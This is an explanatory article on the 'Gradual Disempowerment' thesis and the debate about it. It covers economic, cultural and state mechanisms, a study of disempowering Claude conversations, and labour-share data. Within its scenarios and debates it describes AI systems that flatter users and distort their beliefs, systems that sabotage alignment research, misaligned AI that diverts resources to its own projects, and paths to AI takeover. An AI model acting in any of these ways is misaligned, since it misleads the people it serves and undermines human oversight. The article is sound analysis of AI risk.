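Kulveit and colleagues use the word "aligned" for whole societies as well as for AI systems. An economy or a government is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. Their claims, in order, are:

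1. Large systems such as governments and economies are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
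4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
6. If several of them drift at once, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

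Most of the argument rests on the claim about dependence. Elections and boycotts are visible forms of influence, but people also have influence because institutions depend on them. A government builds schools partly because its economy needs educated workers, whether or not voters ask for schools. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a large society without it. Deliberate influence often relies on the same dependence. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the customers have money to withhold.

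The premise is consistent with the fact that states have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide. Even the worst states needed people to run them, which left some people with influence, and these states tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs.

### The economy

By the paper's figures, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour has been around 60%. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make money by producing those things. Nobody has to plan the supply of coffee, for example, because farmers, shippers and baristas all earn a living from people who can afford a cup.

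Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly do both. If it replaces most human work, wages will no longer be companies' main expense, and without very large redistribution, people will have less to spend.

Companies have several reasons to replace workers with AI. As in the production web, a company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that does not. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system as many times as it can pay for the computing power. Employers owe payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but very little comparable for software. And if students and employers expect AI to take over a job soon, they stop investing in the skills it requires, which makes the replacement more likely.

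A period of good wages would not disprove the argument. The paper includes a simplified model, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time. Wages in the model rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of harm. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Suppose, for example, that the economy grows a hundredfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 5%. People can buy five times as much as before, but the other 95% of spending goes to projects they don't choose and may not understand, such as enormous computing facilities.

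The supply of land, however, doesn't grow a hundredfold. If everyone, including the AI-run companies, spends the same fraction of their budget on land, people with 5% of the spending can afford only 5% of the land. They could be five times richer in manufactured goods and entertainment and still have trouble finding somewhere to live or grow food. Rising prices for scarce resources can therefore turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment.

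People who already owned land could refuse to sell it. Christiano's savings example also suggested that people who spend a little more on human welfare would keep most of their share of a growing economy. Both points assume that ownership stays secure and that owners decide how to use their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that capital does not protect power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats did not starve, though, so the example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

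### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as an evolutionary process in which beliefs, customs, stories and songs spread or die out. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and currencies do, and others because they exploit psychological weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed people to adopt them and pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared when their community failed, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be.

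AI could weaken that limit by producing most of what people read, watch and hear, and by choosing which of it reaches them. Some of the demand comes from people's own wishes, since a chatbot can be patient and affectionate at any hour, as few friends can, and AI can write songs and stories to suit one person's taste. Once most conversation and entertainment passes through AI, anyone who avoids it becomes more isolated.

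The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The harm was small, but Sydney survived as a piece of culture partly because machines reproduce it easily.

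Speed is a separate danger. Societies took decades to learn how to handle spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds. If AI can test millions of variations of a conspiracy theory or a political slogan, people may have no time to learn to resist them, even if every variation is meant only to please a human audience.

The paper's example of relative cultural disempowerment is the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Digital media and modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human culture as a whole might likewise flourish but be marginal. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems produce culture mostly for one another, and people can neither follow it nor benefit from it, or they become a resource in ideological battles they don't understand.

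The cultural mechanism is harder to separate from the others than the paper suggests. Media companies that earn their money from human audiences have a reason to please them, though not necessarily to do them good. An anti-human culture becomes profitable only if human customers no longer matter much, so the economic mechanism would already have to be far advanced. Culture also shapes what people want, so people who have lost influence might not mind, and complaints would then be a poor warning sign.

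### The state

States have historically needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A state that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reason to offer schools and political rights. The paper also mentions South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their authoritarian governments invested in education.

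AI could reduce all of these needs. If most output comes from AI, so does most tax revenue, and a government gains less revenue from a healthy and educated population. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance carry neither risk. Legislatures and courts might rely on AI to draft and interpret laws until the law became too complex for citizens to use without AI.

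The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Such a government can ignore much of the public and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have given their citizens public jobs and subsidised services while allowing them little say in government, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

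Rentier states are useful evidence, but they do not settle how an established democracy would respond. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Oil states also still need human soldiers, police and civil servants, so a state that lived on AI profits and used AI for those jobs would depend on its citizens less than any oil state does.

Such a state might look successful at first, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI for guidance on which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones. In the absolute version, the state would protect its own power and treat citizens as a nuisance or a threat.

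### Why a remedy in one domain can fail in another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to repair the economy, or culture to repair the state, often moves the burden to a system that is itself becoming less dependent on people.

| Remedy | What it would fix | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income | Lost wages | Citizens depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes |
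| The state regulates AI-generated media | Harmful culture | The government gains power over what citizens read and believe |
| Citizens get more direct control over laws | An unresponsive state | Policy becomes more exposed to opinions that AI has shaped |
| One country restricts AI by itself | All three problems within that country | Countries that do not restrict AI become more powerful |

The income payments show the problem most clearly. Citizens have some leverage over a government that depends on taxes from their wages, but if they depend on its payments instead, the government has leverage over them. The tax that *Position* proposes would also weaken citizens' leverage, because it gives the state revenue that doesn't come from their work. The paper urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to care. Acting early would help, but somebody would still have to make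 sure that later governments kept paying.

Companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them make more money. The tobacco industry did this for decades, but many governments eventually restricted tobacco anyway, so influence can also run the other way, from public opinion to the state to the market. Kulveit and colleagues establish that links between domains can spread harm, but not that the links will spread harm faster than they correct it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario extends present trends and includes only feedback that makes matters worse.

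"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests responses including compulsory human oversight for critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. It says restrictions would probably be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a restriction gives up, the more people gain by evading it. It also says nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

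### The premises that make structure a source

Unlike most accounts of AI catastrophe, this argument assumes that disempowerment could happen without AI systems seeking power or coordinating against people, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. The production web scenario, by contrast, seems to depend on machines ceasing to serve their owners.

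Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system how to raise the most revenue over the next 20 years. The system honestly answers that data centres now yield more revenue than skilled workers, and the minister moves money from universities to power stations. The system has done what its designers and user wanted, and the minister meant no harm. Similar decisions elsewhere make educated citizens matter slightly less to the next budget. A minister who refused might only weaken the country against its rivals, so the process plausibly passes the one-agent test.

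In terms of the remaining-risk test, Kulveit and colleagues claim that the probability of catastrophe stays above zero even when there is no misuse or misalignment (M is zero). Not all of their examples fit. A government that deliberately uses AI to crush peaceful protest is misusing it, so that example doesn't count towards the remaining risk. M must also exclude the outcome itself, so it covers misaligned AI systems but not economies and states that are "misaligned" in the paper's sense. Critics argue that misaligned AI or a small ruling group actually causes the catastrophe in these stories, and the argument's strength depends on whether a version without either is believable.

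*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost practical influence over important decisions, and they must have permanently lost any realistic way to regain it. Even a large loss of influence would therefore not make structural risk a source of catastrophe if people could still reverse it. Depending on AI does not by itself meet the conditions, just as depending on electricity doesn't. A country would not meet the second condition if it could still vote to take its tax office back from AI and its officials could carry out the decision.

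Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could lead to extinction because people need a lot of land, energy and other resources, and would no longer have the power to secure them. They quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. In 2021 he put the chance of a similar outcome at 10% or more. Both figures are personal judgements, and Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own.

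### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when the paper came out. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

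The study measures "situational disempowerment", the extent to which a person believes false things about their situation, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values. In the study's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into valuing it less, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

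A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
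|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | About 0.3% |

Conversations with severe potential to distort value judgements or actions were rarer than those with severe potential to distort beliefs, but still more common than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. The cases included users who came to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them, and others who sent a partner a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations.

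The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to the chat to say so. But the researchers studied only one company's chatbot and looked at each conversation separately, and they warn against treating the rates as precise.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a change in topics does not fully explain the increase. But people choose whether to leave a rating, and the kind of person who leaves one may have changed. As models make fewer simple errors, for example, complaints about errors become rarer and personal conversations make up more of the sample.

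Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a company that trained its model on approval alone might make the problem worse. This supports the claim that existing incentives already reward some harmful behaviour. Developers use preference models in training to predict which answers people will prefer. But in a test on 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers that Anthropic's preference model scored highest neither increased nor reduced disempowering answers by much.

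None of these results measures a loss of human influence over the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than situational disempowerment, and note that it could happen whether or not the situational kind does. A well-informed person who acts on their own values can still lose their job and their political influence. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, one connection between the two: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if those teams' work reflects human values less faithfully, important work will gradually reflect them less too.

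### Workers' share of income

If AI were replacing human labour throughout the economy, workers' share of income should fall. Kulveit and colleagues describe the US share as remarkably stable at around 60% of GDP for over a century, but the data they cite, from the Penn World Table, begin only in 1950. In the current version of those data, the share peaks at 64.9% in 1970, then falls to 59.2% in 2019 and 56.8% in 2023 (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, FRED, *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*).

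In the third quarter of 2026, employees' wages and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The gap between this figure and the Penn World Table's 60% doesn't show that workers lost ten percentage points, because the two figures measure different things. Gross domestic income should in theory equal GDP, so the main difference is that the 49.6% covers only employees, while the Penn World Table also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

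On a consistent measure, FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, employee pay fell from 53.0% in 2021 to 51.4% in 2024 and 50.9% in 2025. The drop to 49.6% is 1.3 points from the 2025 average and 3.4 points from 2021. The share may be below half in 2026 for the first time since 1929, when it was 49.5%. Another official measure, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers businesses outside farming and was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (BLS, 2026).

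All three measures have fallen, but AI is unlikely to explain most of the decline. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The Bahraini news site GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, and more recently to automation and potentially AI as well. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the decline reflects changes in how business income is recorded. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains predate AI.

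Even if labour's share of income falls from 53.0% to 49.6%, total pay still rises as long as total income grows by more than about 7%. A falling share also does not show that people have lost control, because the rest of the income goes largely to human shareholders and business owners, who decide how to use it. Pensioners earn no wages but have a great deal of political influence in many democracies. To detect disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision.

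### Observed, extrapolated and unprecedented links

The argument needs a chain of developments, and the evidence becomes much thinner towards the end of it.

| Link in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Organisations use AI for work and judgement that people used to provide | Observed |
| Some people hand personal decisions to AI and approve of the result | Observed, but rarely in severe form |
| Labour receives a smaller share of income | Observed in the United States, mostly before AI could have had much effect |
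| Governments that need citizens' taxes less also listen to them less | Observed in some oil states, though not in every country with oil |
| AI causes a large and lasting fall in wages and consumer power | Extrapolated |
| Losses in the economy, culture and state reinforce one another faster than people can correct them | Extrapolated |
| A state or economy runs with almost no human labour | No precedent |
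| People permanently lose every realistic way to regain influence | No precedent |

The labour market does not yet show a large fall in wages. In a February 2026 speech, *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, Barr said that US employment was stabilising after a slowdown. He warned of a possible "jobless boom", in which productivity rises while many people become almost unemployable. But this was one of three scenarios, and the indicators at the time pointed to gradual adoption, according to HR Grapevine's *Federal Reserve chief warns rapid AI adoption could leave many 'essentially unemployable'* (2026).

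*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models institutions that attend to visible crises and neglect long-term planning. In its simulations, human capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These dates come from equations that assume reduced human capacity leads to more delegation, which reduces capacity further. The simulations can't confirm that assumption, and the dates aren't based on observations of any government.

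History offers little guidance in either direction on the last two links. Every oppressive state so far has needed human soldiers and workers, and optimists can point out that many of these states eventually fell or reformed. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that those states remained open to change because they needed people, and that AI would remove that need. This answer is logically sound, but it means that past recoveries cannot count against the theory, which makes the theory hard to test before disempowerment is well advanced.

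Better measurement would help, but researchers have not agreed on what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even in military AI, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. Small losses of control might also go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. The most useful missing measurement is the threshold beyond which lost influence becomes critical, which Kulveit and colleagues list among their open problems.

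## Does gradual disempowerment depend on misalignment or on power concentration?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that all humans could lose control of the future even if every AI system did what its designers intended. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts this. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or leave some humans in charge, because aligned AI systems serve somebody who still has power. In the versions that rely on misalignment, structure is a risk factor.

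Davidson accepts that there are coherent stories in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved, but he guesses that they are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He spent only a couple of days on the paper and calls his notes very rough. A tenth of a large risk can still matter. For example, a tenth of Ord's one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI is one in a hundred, though combining two people's guesses like this gives only a rough sense of scale.

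### Income from property

If AI does all the work, people stop earning wages, but Davidson points out that they would still own the companies, machines and land. All income would go to human owners unless AI systems earned wages, and competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly add more computers. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Owners would not need any skill, since AI could invest for them. Competition doesn't obviously favour AI systems that own property either, because a human owner can tell a system to make as much money as possible without checking in. Since only a small fraction of people own much capital, Davidson expects economic power to become very concentrated, but among humans.

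Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied in the comments that property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them. A tax on AI also needs a state to collect and distribute it. He added that income can belong to people in name only. For example, British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. The monarch once had a large say in the rates and could spend the money, but now has almost no say in either.

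Davidson asked why this would be a new problem, given that property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant, answering for Kulveit, said that people who lose their savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This seems right. Even if the state were as trustworthy as before, people would have nothing to fall back on if it failed them.

The same participant noted that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advisers were. A reader objected that such rules would exclude AI systems at least as strictly as people. Davidson concluded that the rules would concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest, which fits his own prediction better than Kulveit's.

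David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how humans would lose even a small permanent income from property. He imagines a long period in which the machine economy grows and people live comfortably in luxury apartments. Eventually land or energy becomes scarce again, and the government comes to see it as decadent for ten or a hundred people to occupy an acre whose resources could run millions of virtual beings. This story needs officials or voters who would rather give the acre to the virtual beings, so it depends on a change in culture as well as economics.

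### Who shapes what people want

Davidson expects that if people have most of the money, they will decide what kind of culture succeeds, even if AI produces nearly all of it. Some content would exploit their weaknesses, as some apps already do. But its victims would visibly do badly and lose status. Other people, including later generations, would copy those who flourished instead. An ideology that favoured human extinction would also have to overcome people's strong biological wish to stay alive.

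Kulveit objected that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them, so whoever produces most of the culture can change what the customers want. He gives the example of political discussion on Twitter, where he says anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence the opinions of people as rich as Elon Musk, whose wealth is more than ten million times that of the accounts' owners. Davidson answered that humans would own and control the AI systems that produce culture. But owners may not do much to guide what those systems produce. People already make clickbait because it pays, and shareholders in a company that sells attention may never ask how its content affects the audience.

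Another commenter compared this with the French court before the Revolution, which read Voltaire although he was hostile to it. The commenter suspected that the aristocrats would have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered them, but there wasn't one. AI could end such shortages. Even if groups that favour humans paid for only 1% of all content, they might produce enough good material to compete for people's attention.

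Nobody has tested either prediction. The Claude study gives Kulveit some support. Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average, so customer demand does not reliably filter out harmful material. But the study doesn't show that a whole society would keep choosing such material as the results became obvious.

### Presidents, chief executives and kings

Davidson counts dozens of people who control the leading states and AI companies. He accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence, but cannot see how these leaders would lose theirs without misalignment. He argues that truthful AI advisers would warn them of the danger. The leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes stable cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. At worst, they could shelter in bunkers while their AI delegates competed, and later take control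 of whatever the delegates had won.

Kulveit thinks this misdescribes how states and large companies work. A prime minister or chief executive often serves the institution more than they direct it, and gets status and money in return. He expects the institution's AI systems to serve the institution too. If US government systems were loyal to the government in general, officials would end up approving decisions they had not really made. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that.

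Davidson asked what would make government AI loyal to the state rather than to the people running it, and why those people would not notice and change its goals. He also asked why a system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated the paper with its authors, suggested an answer to the first question, though he doubted it. People who fear a coup may deliberately make government AI loyal to institutions so that no leader can use it to seize power, and this protection against power concentration could make it easier for all humans to lose control.

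Kulveit pointed out that the British government still does many things in the king's name, as an example of how formal power can become empty. A commenter replied that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament. Later monarchs gave up the rest of their power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to Charles I and to Louis XVI of France. By the commenter's analogy, AI systems would violently take over some countries and the others would then surrender, which is much closer to a conventional AI takeover. The commenter allowed that persuasion also played a part, since kings and aristocrats read commoners' arguments against them and sometimes agreed. Another reader noted that medieval kings had never been as powerful as they looked, because they depended on wealthy lords who could remove them.

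The history of the monarchy supports Kulveit's claim that someone can keep an office after losing the power that went with it. But kings lost power to other people, who wanted it and were willing to fight for it. If AI systems took power from humans this way against their developers' wishes, they would be misaligned. Kulveit still needs a case in which power passes to an institution that no group of humans controls.

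### Would honest advisers be enough?

Greenblatt argued that gradual disempowerment would not be an existential threat if each AI system could be relied on to serve a particular person. People would ask their systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or government, and reject any that would lead to all humans losing control. Shareholders, for example, could vote against plans that would leave them dead or powerless. Even if nobody cooperated, he expected ordinary self-interest to keep most of the power with some humans. Davidson adds that a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, which a sudden takeover might not.

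Kulveit doubted that anyone is seriously trying to build AI loyal to individuals in this way. He imagined a polite assistant that confirms its user is losing power and says the solution is a massive reform of government. It then declines to help, because its overseers are loyal to the government, and offers mental health advice instead.

A defender of the paper argued that competitors would have no time for advice. In the defender's example, two teams of people and AI compete, and only the stronger survives the week. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender expected Team A to survive, but with its humans no longer in power.

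Greenblatt answered that B could give its AI nearly the same freedom by asking for as much long-run power as possible for B's humans and letting the AI decide how to get it. Keeping the humans alive would take few resources, since feeding everyone takes only about 1% of the world's economic output today. If B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, B wins almost half the time.

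Greenblatt also considered what would happen if alignment were unsolved. Suppose B stops for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. B then needs a lead of more than one month, which it has in two cases out of six. Its chance of winning with aligned AI is

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

Without a competitor, B could take the same month and have a chance of 1/2. Competition cuts that chance to 1/6, but only by making misalignment harder to fix, so in this model structure is a large risk factor rather than a source of catastrophe.

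The model has only two teams, one of which wins. Greenblatt conceded that, even with aligned AI, everyone could in principle seek power and do each other so much damage that no human ended up with much. He saw no plausible case in which this would happen.

One of the paper's authors suggested that loyal AI representatives might still fail to solve collective action problems, in which each person acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off. For example, several small states in an arms race might each have a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats could negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to make binding threats first, or the weaker states might reject a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear of losing out later. The author was unsure which outcome was more likely, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

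The author also compared people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have loyal human representatives. Other humans care only about their own growth, and because they have no monkeys to look after, they gradually become richer than the representatives. These richer humans bid up the price of the forest until even monkeys with investments have to sell, and the monkeys go broke paying rent.

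The powerful humans in the monkey story work for no monkey. Their equivalent in our world would be AI systems that work for no person, and the story needs a reason why people would create them. Kulveit would answer that institutions create them. The arms race is a better example because it doesn't require any AI diplomat to be disloyal. But leaders can stay in charge throughout an arms race, and the obvious catastrophe it could end in is war, which is a separate hazard. Showing that structure is a source would also require explaining why states hand over command permanently.

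### AI that is slightly misaligned

Davidson considers gradual disempowerment most distinctive if AI systems remain somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. He doubts this would last, because companies could assign millions of AI systems to alignment research, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human, for the years that disempowerment would take. If the systems were aligned well enough to help, each improvement in alignment would make the next easier. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

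He admits there are possibilities in between. Systems might be indifferent to alignment research without sabotaging it, or alignment might become harder as AI takes on more complex work. A participant describing Kulveit's view added that AI might seem perfectly aligned for years because its faults appear only over long periods. Companies might also build systems that are excellent at profitable work but poor at foreseeing this kind of social problem.

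*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how a small fault in an AI adviser could matter more over time. A system that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops questioning it, and its earlier answers affect how quickly that happens. A test before release might show that no single answer could do much harm, but it would not measure this growth in influence. An honest adviser could gain just as much trust, so the process is dangerous mainly when something is already wrong with the advice.

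Duvenaud's forecast fits the view that structural AI risk is a risk factor better than the view that it is a source of catastrophe. He told Wiblin that, in the most likely future, gradual disempowerment partly unfolds and then alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, but this figure covers all causes and does not measure the structural risk that would remain if AI were aligned.

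### Davidson's case against his own view

Davidson also tried to construct the best argument for the other side. In his first scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for customers. The AI systems are misaligned but don't seek power, and anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. Eventually, to stay competitive, people have to use AI that gives them a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99% of the resources to the AI's own projects. People adopt beliefs that justify this, such as the view that AI deserves to inherit the future.

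The blocs cannot agree to stop, partly because they cannot check one another's AI. One side's AI would have to inspect the other's code and training data, but the other side will not allow this because it cannot verify that the inspector won't pass on its secrets. Leaders also feel little urgency because they expect to live comfortably while humanity loses nearly everything it might have had. The story still requires misalignment. Davidson found it coherent, though he thought cultural changes this large were unlikely if the older generation no longer died off.

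In his second attempt, he assumes researchers have solved alignment. Companies know how to make truthful AI but do not sell it, because customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political side. Governments want AI that justifies their competitive decisions. Companies don't like to admit what they are selling, so eventually even their own staff lack a truthful system. As the danger grows, nobody gets a clear warning. A few people still want the truth, but they control less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote.

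This directly answers Greenblatt by explaining why honest advisers might not exist even though companies could build them. Davidson found it more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks the risk is fairly small, because AI has to be truthful about anything users can check, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. He also thinks companies could use truthful models internally, and their employees would have strong reasons to want them.

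The Claude users' ratings make part of the story believable, but the whole story requires the same failure in nearly every company and government at once, for many years. One well-funded company or intelligence agency with an honest AI system could warn everyone else, although people might dismiss the warning as an attack on them.

### What "aligned" means

The two sides can disagree about whether a story contains misalignment because an AI can do what its developers want and still mislead its users, as the flattering chatbots do.

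Kulveit distinguished between two standards for alignment. Under the first, which he considers fairly common, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. He believes that gradual disempowerment can then happen without misalignment and without ending in power concentration. Under the second, more demanding standard, an aligned AI carries out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Kulveit agreed that under this standard, the convincing stories of gradual disempowerment depend on misalignment or power concentration.

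| Case | Does what the developer approves | Serves humanity's considered wishes |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters users because its company wants them to keep using it | Aligned | Misaligned |
| A finance ministry's AI correctly advises that data centres raise more revenue than schools, and the advice gradually leaves citizens powerless | Aligned | Misaligned |
| An AI system helps its owner dominate everyone else | Aligned, but misused | Misaligned |

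People would presumably not choose to lose control of their future, so the more demanding standard of alignment makes structure a risk factor by definition. That conclusion is not evidence about how competition or governments behave. The standard also makes solving most political problems part of "solving alignment".

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call AI aligned if it acts as its users or designers intend, which is close to Kulveit's weaker definition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) They list "gradual aligned AGI takeover" separately from takeover by misaligned AI and from misuse. They think each rests on substantively different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Davidson's objection challenges that independence, because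 he thinks most of the danger in gradual takeover comes from misaligned AI and misuse.

Kulveit and Davidson disagree about more than definitions. When Kulveit explained which definition he meant, Davidson replied that he still disagreed. He said that if AI did what its developers approved and resolved conflicts about as well as a fairly competent person, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. The factual question between them is whether competition and institutions can take power from everyone while each AI system obeys its developer.

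### If a few people keep power

The other half of Davidson's objection is that aligned AI would leave some humans in control. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains why this may not be reassuring. If AI were powerful enough to dominate humanity and fully aligned with a few people, those people could take control however they chose, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much power.

Davidson finds gradual disempowerment much more convincing as an explanation of how a few people could end up with power without trying to seize it. These people would own the capital and run the AI systems, and would let markets, competition and cultural change make everyone else irrelevant. A group might instead seize control in a coup, which would be misuse of AI.

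Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, described a possible scenario in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Elections continue in the United States, but parties choose candidates using biased AI from large technology companies, and those candidates tend to approve of what the companies do. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best payments from the state. People are getting richer and accept the arrangement. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what the public believes.

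Such an arrangement might last. Hadshar noted that Nazi Germany fell because other powers conquered it, and the Soviet Union partly because countries with a different system outcompeted it. A single dominant power would have no such rivals. Several powers could also divide the world's resources and use AI to enforce the deal forever, if that is technically possible.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that concentrated influence alone does not establish a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. An argument for either must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why people cannot correct it. Writers also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. In the debate over the paper, one commenter argued that humanity's potential would technically survive if a billionaire killed almost everyone and lived on with obedient AI. Another found this disgusting and saw a terrible loss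 of human diversity. If a catastrophe is a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future, permanent rule by a handful of people plausibly qualifies, because nearly all of humanity would have lost that ability.

This weakens Davidson's case for treating structural risk as a risk factor. If markets and competition permanently concentrate power, with aligned AI and nobody planning it, there is no misuse or misalignment to prevent. Replacing one billionaire or minister would change little. Structure would then be a source of catastrophe, even though some humans would still be in charge. Davidson's objection counts against the claim that all humans would lose power, but not against the claim that most would.

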